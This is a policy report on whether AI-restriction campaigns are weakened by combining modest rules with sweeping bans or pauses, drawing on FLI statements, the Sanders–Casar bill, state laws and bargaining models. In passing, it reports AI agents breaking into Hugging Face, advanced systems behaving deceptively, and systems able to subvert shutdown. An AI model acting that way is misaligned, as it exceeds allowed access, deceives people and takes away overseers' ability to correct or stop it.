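# Whether combining modest and sweeping demands weakens campaigns to restrict AI development

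## What it means to combine modest and sweeping demands

Campaigns to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask for both practical rules that a legislature could pass this year and a halt, ban or treaty that would change the course of the whole field. For example, a campaign group might ask a state legislature for a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the state within three days. The same letter might ask the legislature to back a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A legislator who reads the letter may think the reporting law is minor by comparison and vote for it. She may also conclude that the group wants to shut the industry down, and disregard the letter. Or she may have already made up her mind about incident reporting, in which case asking for the ban neither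 helps nor hurts the group.

Advocates disagree about which of these is most likely, and they have had little evidence to draw on. In *tlevin's Shortform*, the forum writer tlevin warned that radical proposals can make their proposers and allies look unreasonable, but admitted knowing of little systematic evidence on either side. Leahy and Gabe, by contrast, challenge advocates who would like AI progress to stop but ask only for what seems feasible, for fear of losing credibility on those feasible demands.

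A modest demand is a measure that existing institutions could adopt soon and that lets AI development continue. Examples include incident reporting and mandatory safety testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A sweeping demand is a measure that would halt or forbid a line of AI development, or that needs worldwide agreement. The ban in the letter meets both criteria, while a pause in one country is sweeping only because it would halt development.

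How much a ban on superintelligence would forbid depends on its wording, which varies between proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a petition to prohibit systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a lower threshold. It would ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A model that equalled people at many tasks without outperforming them would be banned under that summary but not under the petition.

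### The line moves

Two clauses of a California bill show how opponents can treat a modest measure as sweeping. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither clause would have stopped anyone from building AI. Yet Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill, arguing that it would kill innovation, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill also had stricter provisions, including a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the veto was not a judgment on these two clauses alone.

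The audit clause also faced a shortage of auditors. When the California Assembly considered a successor bill, SB 53, committee staff explained that annual audits would not become mandatory until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. If a modest demand is one that existing institutions could adopt soon, annual audits were arguably not yet modest in 2024. Incident reporting became law first, in a looser form. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the deadline in SB 53 as fifteen days, or 24 hours when the public faces an imminent threat.

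In July 2026 Illinois enacted both the 72-hour deadline and the annual audit. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and the state's House passed it unanimously, though the trade group TechNet objected to the audits. The audits begin in 2028, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to them in California or New York law. They are narrower than the 2024 version, since the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Still, less than two years after the veto, the largest developers publicly supported a bill with a similar clause.

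Whether a demand counts as modest or sweeping depends on audiences as well as institutions. The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study systematically how radicals affect the moderates in their own movement. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he classes a group as radical or moderate according to how much legitimacy outside audiences grant its aims, rhetoric and tactics. Audiences can change their minds in either direction. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, had softened that position by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow development down. The same call for a slowdown would have sounded different to him in each of those years.

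### Four forms of coupling

Coupling means presenting a modest demand and a sweeping one together. It takes four forms, and the group could rewrite its letter to fit any of them.

- On a shared platform, one document lists both demands and the legislature could grant either alone: "Pass an incident-reporting law, and support a worldwide ban on superintelligence."
- In a staged demand, the campaign openly calls the modest measure a first step towards the sweeping one: "Pass an incident-reporting law, so that we can begin the road to a worldwide ban."
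- In a conditional package, the legislature may grant neither demand without the other: "Pass the reporting law and endorse the ban together, or do neither."
- In a division of labour, the coupling runs across a movement: one group writes to ask for incident reporting and nothing else, while another pickets the capitol for a ban.

Real cases don't always fit these categories neatly. A bill that lists several measures looks like a shared platform, but unless someone amends it, legislators must accept or reject the whole text, so it works as a package when they vote. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) comes close to a conditional package because it would stop the building of data centres until Congress legislates AI safeguards, but the sweeping measure would come first and the safeguards would end it. Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon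 spoke at the same Washington conference in September 2026 but had no shared platform. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Sanders called for a pause, a permanent ban and a treaty with China, while Bannon called for a slower pace, a national regulator and a technological quarantine of China.

One mechanism, the contrast effect, is common to all four forms. A request seems smaller or more reasonable when people see it beside a larger one, so the effect needs only an audience that notices both. Politicians use it deliberately. At the signing of the Illinois bill, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than a ban or a hands-off approach, which placed his own bill between the two extremes. It is unclear whether the comparison changed any votes.

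A staged demand puts that effect at risk because it makes the modest measure a first step toward the sweeping one. A legislator who finds incident reports useful in themselves may refuse to require them if they are a step toward restrictions she opposes. On the other side, supporters of a ban who would dismiss a reporting law on its own as a token concession may work for it once they know it is meant to lead to a ban.

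No state legislature can deliver a worldwide ban, so in a conditional package, a reporting law that depends on one must wait for other governments to agree. Negotiators call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Linkage can help when the parties care about different issues, since each can give way on what matters least to it, but it can also leave everyone with nothing. The usual solution is decoupling, or taking the modest measure out of the package so that the legislature can decide on it alone. Decoupling is harder for a group that has insisted on a conditional package, because it must go back on its word, whereas a group with a shared platform needs little more than a separate bill.

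Under a division of labour, the moderates' letter does not call for a ban, but they still risk losing support because of their association with radicals. Haines uses the term "radical flank effect" for any change, up or down, in support for a movement's moderates that its radicals cause. Grandy and Hiatt explain that moderates may look more reasonable beside radicals, or their audience may lump them all together. Moderates have some control over which happens. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite research on the Texas women's movement in which moderate factions won openings with political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. A group that puts both demands in one letter cannot distance itself from the sweeping one, so findings about radical flanks apply to shared platforms only by analogy.

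### What "weakens" can mean

The claim that demanding a ban weakened the group's campaign could mean several things. Voters may have liked incident reporting less after hearing of it alongside a ban. Officials, who read letters that voters never see and worry about different things, may have become less supportive. The demand may have kept the reporting bill from becoming law, or, if it was badly timed, set back the ban itself. It may also have led companies and trade groups to put more money, lobbyists and advertising into stopping the campaign.

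A campaign can win official support without getting its bill enacted. SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Brice reports that the bill's chance of passing set off the lobbying against it. Opposition can therefore grow because a measure is doing well, and a campaign that met none might have had little chance of success.

The fossil-fuel divestment campaign run by the environmentalist Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org also had mixed results. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment* reports that few institutions sold their holdings and that the share prices of the large fossil-fuel companies barely moved, but its analysis of news articles found that the campaign had greatly altered the American climate debate. The two experiments in *The Radical Flank* also differed in their results. A radical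 flank raised support for moderates in one and lowered support for the radicals themselves in the other.

Some disagreements over strategy are therefore about which outcome matters. If a campaign lost a reporting bill but got three senators to discuss superintelligence in public, a campaigner who cares mainly about the ban might be happy with the result. One who wants regulators to receive incident reports next year would call it a disaster, though neither would have the facts wrong.

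Critics of combining modest and sweeping demands usually have backlash in mind, meaning opposition to a modest measure that would not have arisen without the sweeping demand. Plenty of organised opposition would have arisen anyway. Texas Public Radio describes a political fund, Leading the Future, which campaigns against people who advocate regulation and whose founders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. A fund like that may well quote the call for a ban in its advertisements against an incident-reporting bill. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* notes that radicals make an "easy strawman" for politicians who already want to resist change. The call for a ban gives such politicians a better argument but does not create their opposition. That argument may still win over people who were undecided, and only their opposition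 counts as backlash.

### Alarm as a common cause

Judging whether a sweeping demand helped or hurt a campaign requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without that demand, which nobody can observe. Comparing times when campaigners pressed sweeping demands with times when they did not is misleading, because sweeping demands become more prominent when people are frightened, and frightened people also want modest measures.

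In the autumn of 2026, the mood favoured both sweeping and modest restrictions on AI. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July, and *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) traced much of September's alarm to that hack and to the speed of AI progress. That same month, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and Common Dreams described his bill as a response to security lapses at the leading developers. By 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had reported an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, a business leaders' group calling for mandatory incident reporting,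 and a congresswoman redrafting a bill to expand it. If Congress passes an incident-reporting law in 2027, campaigners for the ban will be able to say that they made it look moderate, but the hack alone may have been the reason it passed.

A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion can be. In it, there are 200 legislative sessions, 100 in calm times and 100 in alarmed times. Legislatures pass incident-reporting laws in 10% of calm sessions and 40% of alarmed ones, whether or not campaigners demand a ban. Campaigners demand one in 10 of the calm sessions and 80 of the alarmed ones. The 90 sessions with a ban campaign then produce 33 laws (1 in calm sessions and 32 in alarmed ones), a rate of 37%. The 110 sessions without one produce 17 laws, or 15%. An observer who ignored the alarm would conclude that demanding a ban more than doubles the chance of a modest law.

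The comparison can also make combined demands look more harmful than they are. Campaigners sometimes escalate after a defeat, in which case calls for a ban will cluster in places where modest bills were already failing. It is also hard to find a case with no sweeping demand, because different groups in the movement take on different roles and one of them is nearly always asking for more. Illinois enacted its law two months before Sanders announced his bill, but by then the Future of Life Institute's petition for a prohibition had been public for months.

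### What each kind of evidence can show

Campaign documents show which demands a group made together and in what form, but not how anyone responded. Bargaining models identify the conditions under which tying two issues together should help or hurt, but not whether a given legislature meets them. Experiments deal best with the problem of alarm, because participants are randomly assigned to see the sweeping demand and all experience the same news. However, they usually measure the opinions ordinary people state shortly after reading a page of text, which is very different from a committee vote.

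Arms control history provides long records of negotiation between real governments. It bears directly on conditional packages and decoupling because diplomats argued for years over whether to take partial measures, such as a test ban, separately from general disarmament. But there are few cases, and states bargaining over their own weapons are only partly comparable to legislators regulating companies. Peace movements resemble AI campaigns more closely, but the problem of alarm applies fully to them because fear of war both drew people to marches and pushed governments to negotiate. Opinion surveys on AI show how many people support each measure separately, but they don't show whether hearing about a ban changes anyone's view of incident reports unless the pollster randomly varies what respondents see first. Only the record of AI bills and campaigns bears directly on whether AI measures pass,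 and it covers just a few years in which the technology, the companies' positions and the public mood all changed at once.

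## How AI campaigns combine their demands

The demands of AI campaigns range from a single sentence to a list of 33 principles. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), combines a six-month halt with a list of reforms. FLI followed it in October 2025 with the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence and in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains the 33 principles. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, urges governments to reach one international agreement. A year later, Sanders and Casar combined a ban, a pause and a new regulator in one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

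| Text | Modest parts | Sweeping parts | Form of coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Seven reforms, among them audits, liability and watermarking | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Shared platform |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | None | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | None within the text |
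| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | None within the text |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Labelling, chatbot testing, developer liability, an off-switch and others | A similar prohibition, and a bar on AI that can improve itself | Shared platform |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Monitoring of frontier AI, approval before release | A permanent ban, a pause with no fixed end, agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide | A package when Congress votes, though several clauses could stand alone |

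None of the five presents a modest law as the first step towards a ban. The 2023 letter and the Sanders–Casar bill reverse that order by calling for a halt first, during which people would write rules.

### A pause beside a list of reforms

FLI wrote the 2023 letter for two audiences. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called on developers to work with policymakers on seven reforms:

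- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking, and other ways to trace where content and leaked models come from
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would bring

The phrase "in parallel" links the pause to the reforms without making either depend on the other. A government could have passed a liability law while training continued, and the laboratories could have paused without new legislation. The pause was more closely tied to FLI's request, outside the list, that laboratories spend it writing shared safety protocols audited by outside experts. They could have written the protocols without pausing, but anyone who thought they needed the time would have seen the pause as a means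 to a fairly modest end.

Some of the seven reforms were more modest than others. A legislature can assign liability by statute, but an auditing system needs auditors, who were still scarce when California considered SB 53. Creating institutions that can protect democracy from disruption would take much more than one bill.

FLI also tried to make the halt look smaller by denying that it wanted a pause on AI development in general. OpenAI had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and FLI agreed and said that point had come. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* argued similarly in 2026, citing statements by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that they would halt or pause work if their safeguards fell behind. Opponents may find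 it harder to call a demand extreme when companies have accepted it in principle. But the companies had promised to restrain themselves when they judged it necessary, and the bill would give that judgement to the government.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and said it did not expect full consensus on such hard questions. Nobody can therefore tell how many of the 27,565 signatures the letter had by 5 May 2023 were in support of the pause and how many were in support of the reforms. Some signatories may have wanted an AI regulator but thought a six-month pause pointless, while others may have wanted the pause but distrusted regulators.

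### One demand at a time

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes dangers of AI, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, in a few short paragraphs that end with one request. It asks governments to agree on limits that no AI developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It does not specify any of those limits.

The demand is sweeping because it needs international agreement, and it contains nothing a state legislature could pass on its own. Its content could still turn out to be mild. Supporters want the red lines to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. If governments agreed only to enforce what companies had already promised, they could claim to have met the call without stopping any current work. People who want very different red lines can therefore support the same text.

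The Statement on Superintelligence is shorter still. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, what the penalty would be, or how to measure consensus. FLI instead aimed to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that the people who hold a view each know that the others hold it too. For example, a senator who privately favours a ban may speak up once she sees a retired admiral's name on the list.

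The two conditions leave room for disagreement about what the signatories were asking for. In Hardin's press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke of what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Bengio wants conditions on development that Moore opposes altogether. All three could sign because the statement does not settle whether the prohibition should ever end.

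This report counts the demand as sweeping, although on Russell's reading it hardly is. It would forbid a line of development from the day it took effect, and developers could not end the prohibition just by passing a test, because the public would also have to agree.

Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a wider demand, for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, including models that companies are already building and selling. Such a moratorium would stop a company from going on to its next model, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence alone would allow it if the model fell short of the threshold. A temporary halt to frontier AI could therefore cost companies far more next year than a permanent ban on something nobody has yet built, even though campaigners sometimes speak of "a pause" as a milder version of "a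 ban".

### Thirty-three principles

A coalition drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration over several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. Its principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies.

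A legislature could enact about a dozen of the principles almost as written. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. They would have to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, to see whether they increased suicidal thoughts or worsened mental illness. People could see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets. Powerful systems would need an off-switch. Developers would be liable for defects, and the time limit for lawsuits would allow for harm that takes years to appear.

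Other principles are aspirations. "Shared Prosperity" means that the economic benefits of AI should reach people broadly, and "Genuine Value Creation" means that developers should work on real problems. Few legislators would oppose either, because neither specifies a measure they could vote on.

The third principle on the list prohibits superintelligence in nearly the same terms as the Statement. The Statement's prohibition would last until scientists agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the Declaration's would last until they agree that it *can* be, which is an easier condition to meet. Another principle, "No Reckless Architectures", is at least as restrictive. It would forbid designing AI that can copy itself, resist shutdown, control weapons of mass destruction or improve itself autonomously. Despite its modest-sounding name, this principle is sweeping too, because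 a bar on self-improvement would close a line of research well before anyone reached superintelligence.

The Declaration is the loosest kind of shared platform. Any legislature could adopt the labelling rule without the rest. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so an organisation can sign without committing to lobby for every part.

The number of demands also affects what an audience notices. Hardin's release on the Declaration mentions labelling, the refusal of legal personhood to AI and criminal liability for some executives, but not the prohibition on superintelligence. A voter who heard of the Declaration through that release would feel no contrast effect, because she would have no sweeping demand to compare with the labelling rule. The ban also wouldn't alarm her, at least until an opponent of labelling pointed it out. The Sanders–Casar bill also combines modest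 measures with a prohibition on superintelligence, but it puts the ban in its title, so audiences are likely to see the two texts as quite different requests.

FLI has also separated its demands by campaign. Early in 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, to press for what it called "commonsense AI safety rules" at state and federal level. Its petition, meanwhile, called for a prohibition. Unlike moderate groups that leave sweeping demands to others, FLI cannot easily disown this one, because the petition is its own.

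### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, clause by clause

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. By then they had changed how they described superintelligence, its central term. Their earlier description included AI that only matched human performance. Under the description in the release for the introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, AI has to exceed "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

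The bill's ban is a stronger demand than FLI's because it is permanent. The prohibition in FLI's Statement would end with scientific consensus and public support, but only a later act of Congress could end the bill's ban. Congress could pass the ban without the rest of the bill, as a criminal law for prosecutors to enforce, but prosecutors would need someone to tell them when a system had crossed the threshold.

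A second prohibition may have more immediate effects. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) had already stated that some advanced systems had behaved deceptively. If deception is defined loosely, the ban could cover models already on sale.

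The sponsors have described in more than one way how dangerous abilities would be handled. In the announcement of 3 September, they included systems able to subvert shutdown commands in the ban. In the summary and the later release, they said a regulator would supervise the removal of that ability, which would let a company repair a model rather than lose it.

The temporary pause would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar told reporters that it would not cover all AI systems. Unlike the six-month pause in FLI's letter, it has no fixed length, so it would continue if Congress were slow to fund the regulator or the regulator were slow to finish its rules. That could push companies to lobby for a working regulator as fast as possible. It could equally lead them to fight the whole bill, since they would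 have no date to plan around. Unlike Sanders's earlier bill on data centres, this one would let the halt end without Congress passing a second law.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier AI at every stage from development to use, and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A new department is a large undertaking, and existing institutions could not get one working soon. Monitoring is a more modest demand because Congress could assign it to an existing agency.

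The approval rule would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing a system and to get its final approval before releasing one to the public. This clause could also stand alone if there were an agency to run it. It lets development continue, so it meets half of the definition of a modest demand. The other half depends on whether any agency has the staff to judge the applications. A regulator that refused every application would, in practice, impose a ban.

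The maximum penalties are 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving the firm. The sponsors compare these with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This clause has no purpose without the pause and the prohibitions, since it sets the penalties for breaching them.

The bill's last clause would make it United States policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls. The department would join the State Department in pursuing the agreements. Congress could order the diplomacy without a ban at home, though American negotiators would then be asking other countries to forbid what the United States allowed. The bill's domestic measures do not depend on a treaty. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory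 American pause without an international agreement. Their position amounts to a conditional package in which the United States stops only if other countries do.

A senator who likes the approval rule but not the ban or the pause could remove those two and keep the department, the monitoring and the approvals. She would have to rewrite the penalties to punish companies for releasing a model without approval. She would also have to give the diplomats a new aim, such as the agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" that Representative Ro Khanna called for in the week the bill was introduced. Her version would be a licensing law, a familiar kind of regulation. She could not keep the pause without the department, because then nothing would end the pause.

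### Who signs what

FLI displayed about 110 names under the 2023 letter as a sample of its most prominent signatories. Most were academics, and the others included the businessman Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of several research and policy organisations. None signed on behalf of a trade union, church or parents' group.

The Statement on Superintelligence had more varied signatories. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on the day of release, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. Those Hardin names include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, a papal adviser on AI and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories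 the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. However, the institute advertised the names of well-known individuals, who can sign a one-sentence statement without consulting an organization's members.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) added organisations as endorsers, and its website displays 42. Three are from organised labour: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The others include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Parents RISE!, the Institute for Family Studies, the consumer group Public Citizen, and campaigns against dangerous AI such as ControlAI and PauseAI. The list of prominent individuals changed less. Of the eleven people Hardin names as endorsing the Declaration, seven also appear in his release on the Statement,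 including Bannon, Rice, Russell and Bengio.

A short text spares its signatories from taking a position on anything else. A pastor who signs the Statement doesn't have to decide what she thinks about AI monopolies, and a union official doesn't have to defend a view on machine personhood. The Statement also gives researchers, as a profession, a say in when the prohibition ends, because it lasts until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to proceed. But a union official who signs has nothing to show members who are worried about their jobs next year.

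The Declaration gives most groups something of their own. Parents get the most precise promises, including the chatbot tests and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. Faith groups get principles on religious practice, family bonds and denying personhood to AI. Researchers get an off-switch, independent safety standards and a requirement that people be able to find out why a system caused harm. Unions get less than their place among the endorsers would suggest. The preamble warns of machines replacing people in most jobs, but the principles only call for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work, and none covers layoffs or collective bargaining. Actors have a more direct interest in the labelling rule, since AI can imitate them.

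In return, each group has to accept the others' causes. The teachers' union has publicly backed a prohibition on superintelligence, and ControlAI has backed a rule that AI therapists must meet the professional duties of human therapists. PauseAI has endorsed a text that doesn't include a general pause.

The 2023 letter also had a list of demands, but no union or church appears in its sample of signatories. Its seven reforms concerned regulators, computing power and audits, which mattered to people who already worked on AI but offered little to a parent. A list's contents therefore seem to matter more than its length in attracting organisations. This is uncertain because by 2026 far more people had used a chatbot or seen their children use one, and FLI had helped bring the organisations together in person before asking for their support. They might have endorsed a shorter text after the same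 meetings.

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill endorse more than signers of either kind of petition, because the bill attaches prison terms to the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

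The Alliance for Secure AI had endorsed the Declaration, including its prohibition, but did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. He may have objected to the bill's penalties or to the permanence of its ban, since the Declaration's prohibition is not permanent and carries no penalties. Or the Alliance may have signed the Declaration mainly for the other 32 principles.

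## Campaigners' arguments and what bargaining models say about them

AI safety advocates have argued over choices like the Alliance for Secure AI's since at least 2023, mostly on internet forums and from intuition. We can use simple bargaining models to work out what would have to be true for each side to be right, but not to decide which side is right. All the numbers in the models below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

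### Asking for more

Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy and campaigned for a pause, argued in 2023 that a large demand makes smaller ones easier to win. Licensing or monitoring looks moderate next to a call for a pause, she reasoned. The call also changes the baseline from today's industry, against which legislators see a safety rule as a loss, to a world where nobody builds the most powerful systems, so legislators expect companies to justify building them.

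Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, rejected this reasoning the week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium bill in 2026. He thinks a radical flank helps only when some moderates want a gentler version of the same thing, and he sees no such moderates here. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Warner and Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours. Leicht expects that condemning the moratorium will become an easy way for lawmakers to show that their own proposals are not against technology.

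Leicht's prediction doesn't quite support his conclusion. A senator who condemns the moratorium to make her own testing bill look friendly to growth is using the contrast effect, and her bill may gain from it. Leicht concedes that good policy needs overreaching ideas to be compared with. His deeper concern is that he expects moderates to take up the popular worry about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

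A large demand might change what legislators want, or only what they will accept. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the second case, using school budgets. A superintendent who wants the largest possible budget puts one figure to a referendum. If residents vote no, spending falls back to a level set by law. In Oregon at the time, that level grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending. The worse the fallback, the more the superintendent could ask for, because residents would rather overpay for schools than underfund them.

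This can be applied to AI by scoring laws on their strictness, with no law at 0, reporting and audits together at 3, a licensing system at 6 and a ban at 10. The legislator with the deciding vote prefers a law at 3, and she dislikes one that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too lax by the same amount.

Suppose she must take an offer or leave it. An offer of 6 is three steps too strict for her and having no law (0) is three steps too lax, so she is indifferent between them. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. (An offer of 5.9 would pass without that assumption.) An offer of 10 is seven steps too strict, so she votes no and the outcome stays at 0. If members can propose amendments, somebody will propose 3, which she prefers to anything else, and the result is 3 whether the first draft set the level at 4 or 10.

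Campaigners are rarely in the superintendent's position, because committee chairs and party leaders decide what comes to a vote and whether anyone may amend it. A ballot initiative is closer to the model because voters can only accept or reject the text. In a legislature that amends freely, a demand for 10 has no effect unless it changes the legislator's own preference. This could lend some support to the view that combining demands makes little difference.

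In this model, Elmore's claim is that the legislator's preference moves. If hearing about a ban shifts her ideal from 3 to 4, a freely amended bill comes out at 4, and the most that a take-it-or-leave-it offer can win rises from 6 to 8. If the ban annoys her and her ideal drops to 2, the amended bill comes out at 2, and an offer of 6, which would have passed before, now fails. The model does not predict which way she will move, and finding out requires experiments on how people respond to large requests.

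Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the proposer knows what voters want. If the legislator's ideal is instead equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, an offer of 4 always passes. An offer of 6 passes two times out of three, so it also averages 4, but it carries a one-in-three risk of no law at all. An offer of 8 passes one time out of three and averages 2.7. Campaigners who agree completely about the legislature could therefore still disagree about strategy. One who values each step of strictness equally has no reason to ask for more than 4, while one who thinks that nothing below 8 would prevent a catastrophe should ask for 8.

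#### What a modest law does to the next demand

The most the legislator will accept is twice her ideal minus the status quo. With no law, that is 6. Once a modest law has moved the status quo to 2, it is only 4, because she keeps the modest law if she rejects the next offer. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that while the status quo is below what the median voter wants, raising it can never increase what the proposer gets, and may reduce it. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to worry that modest laws may reduce the discontent a ban needs to pass.

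But a modest law makes a stricter one easier to pass if it causes more alarm than it relieves. If the reports required by a reporting law are alarming enough to move the legislator's ideal from 3 to 5, the ceiling rises to 8, higher than it was before any law passed.

The ceiling can also disappear when the same person keeps making the offers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can make a new offer after each vote, based on whatever policy that vote left in place. She ends up with her favourite policy wherever she began, even though the voters think ahead and she can't commit to later proposals. The result requires policies to vary in enough ways that she can always find a change that she and some majority both prefer. Policies that differ only in strictness don't meet that condition, but real AI bills, which mix audits,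 penalties, exemptions and spending, may. If they do, a committee chair who favours a ban could start with a modest law without making the ban harder to reach, though a campaign group without such a chair could not count on this.

Elmore's change of baseline looks less safe under the model. Suppose campaigners make a halt the fallback, at 10, and the industry's allies write the offer that would end it. The legislator, who wants 3, would accept anything down to 0 to escape the halt, so a harsh default gives power to whoever drafts the alternative. The data-centre moratorium carries this risk because Congress could end it by passing weak safeguards.

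All of this relies on a very simple model of politics, with one proposer, one vote and known preferences. Rosenthal later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

### Packages that help and packages that block

Asking for two things at once differs from asking for more of one thing, because the people whose votes count may care about different demands. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) treated linking issues as a form of trade through which governments could reach more agreements that benefit them all.

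The same can happen inside a legislature. Suppose a bill needs the votes of two blocs, and each bloc supports any bill it prefers to no bill. Moderates like incident reporting and slightly dislike a formal pledge to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Ban supporters want the pledge but slightly dislike a reporting law on its own, because they fear it will use up the pressure for a ban.

| Proposal | Value to moderates | Value to ban supporters | Result |
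|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law alone | +3 | −1 | Fails |
| Pledge alone | −1 | +4 | Fails |
| Both together | +2 | +3 | Passes |

Now suppose the moderates have the same preferences but need the votes of the industry's allies instead. These legislators would accept a reporting law, perhaps because one predictable rule is better for companies than several unpredictable ones, but they strongly oppose the pledge.

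| Proposal | Value to moderates | Value to industry's allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law alone | +3 | +1 | Passes |
| Pledge alone | −1 | −5 | Fails |
| Both together | +2 | −4 | Fails |

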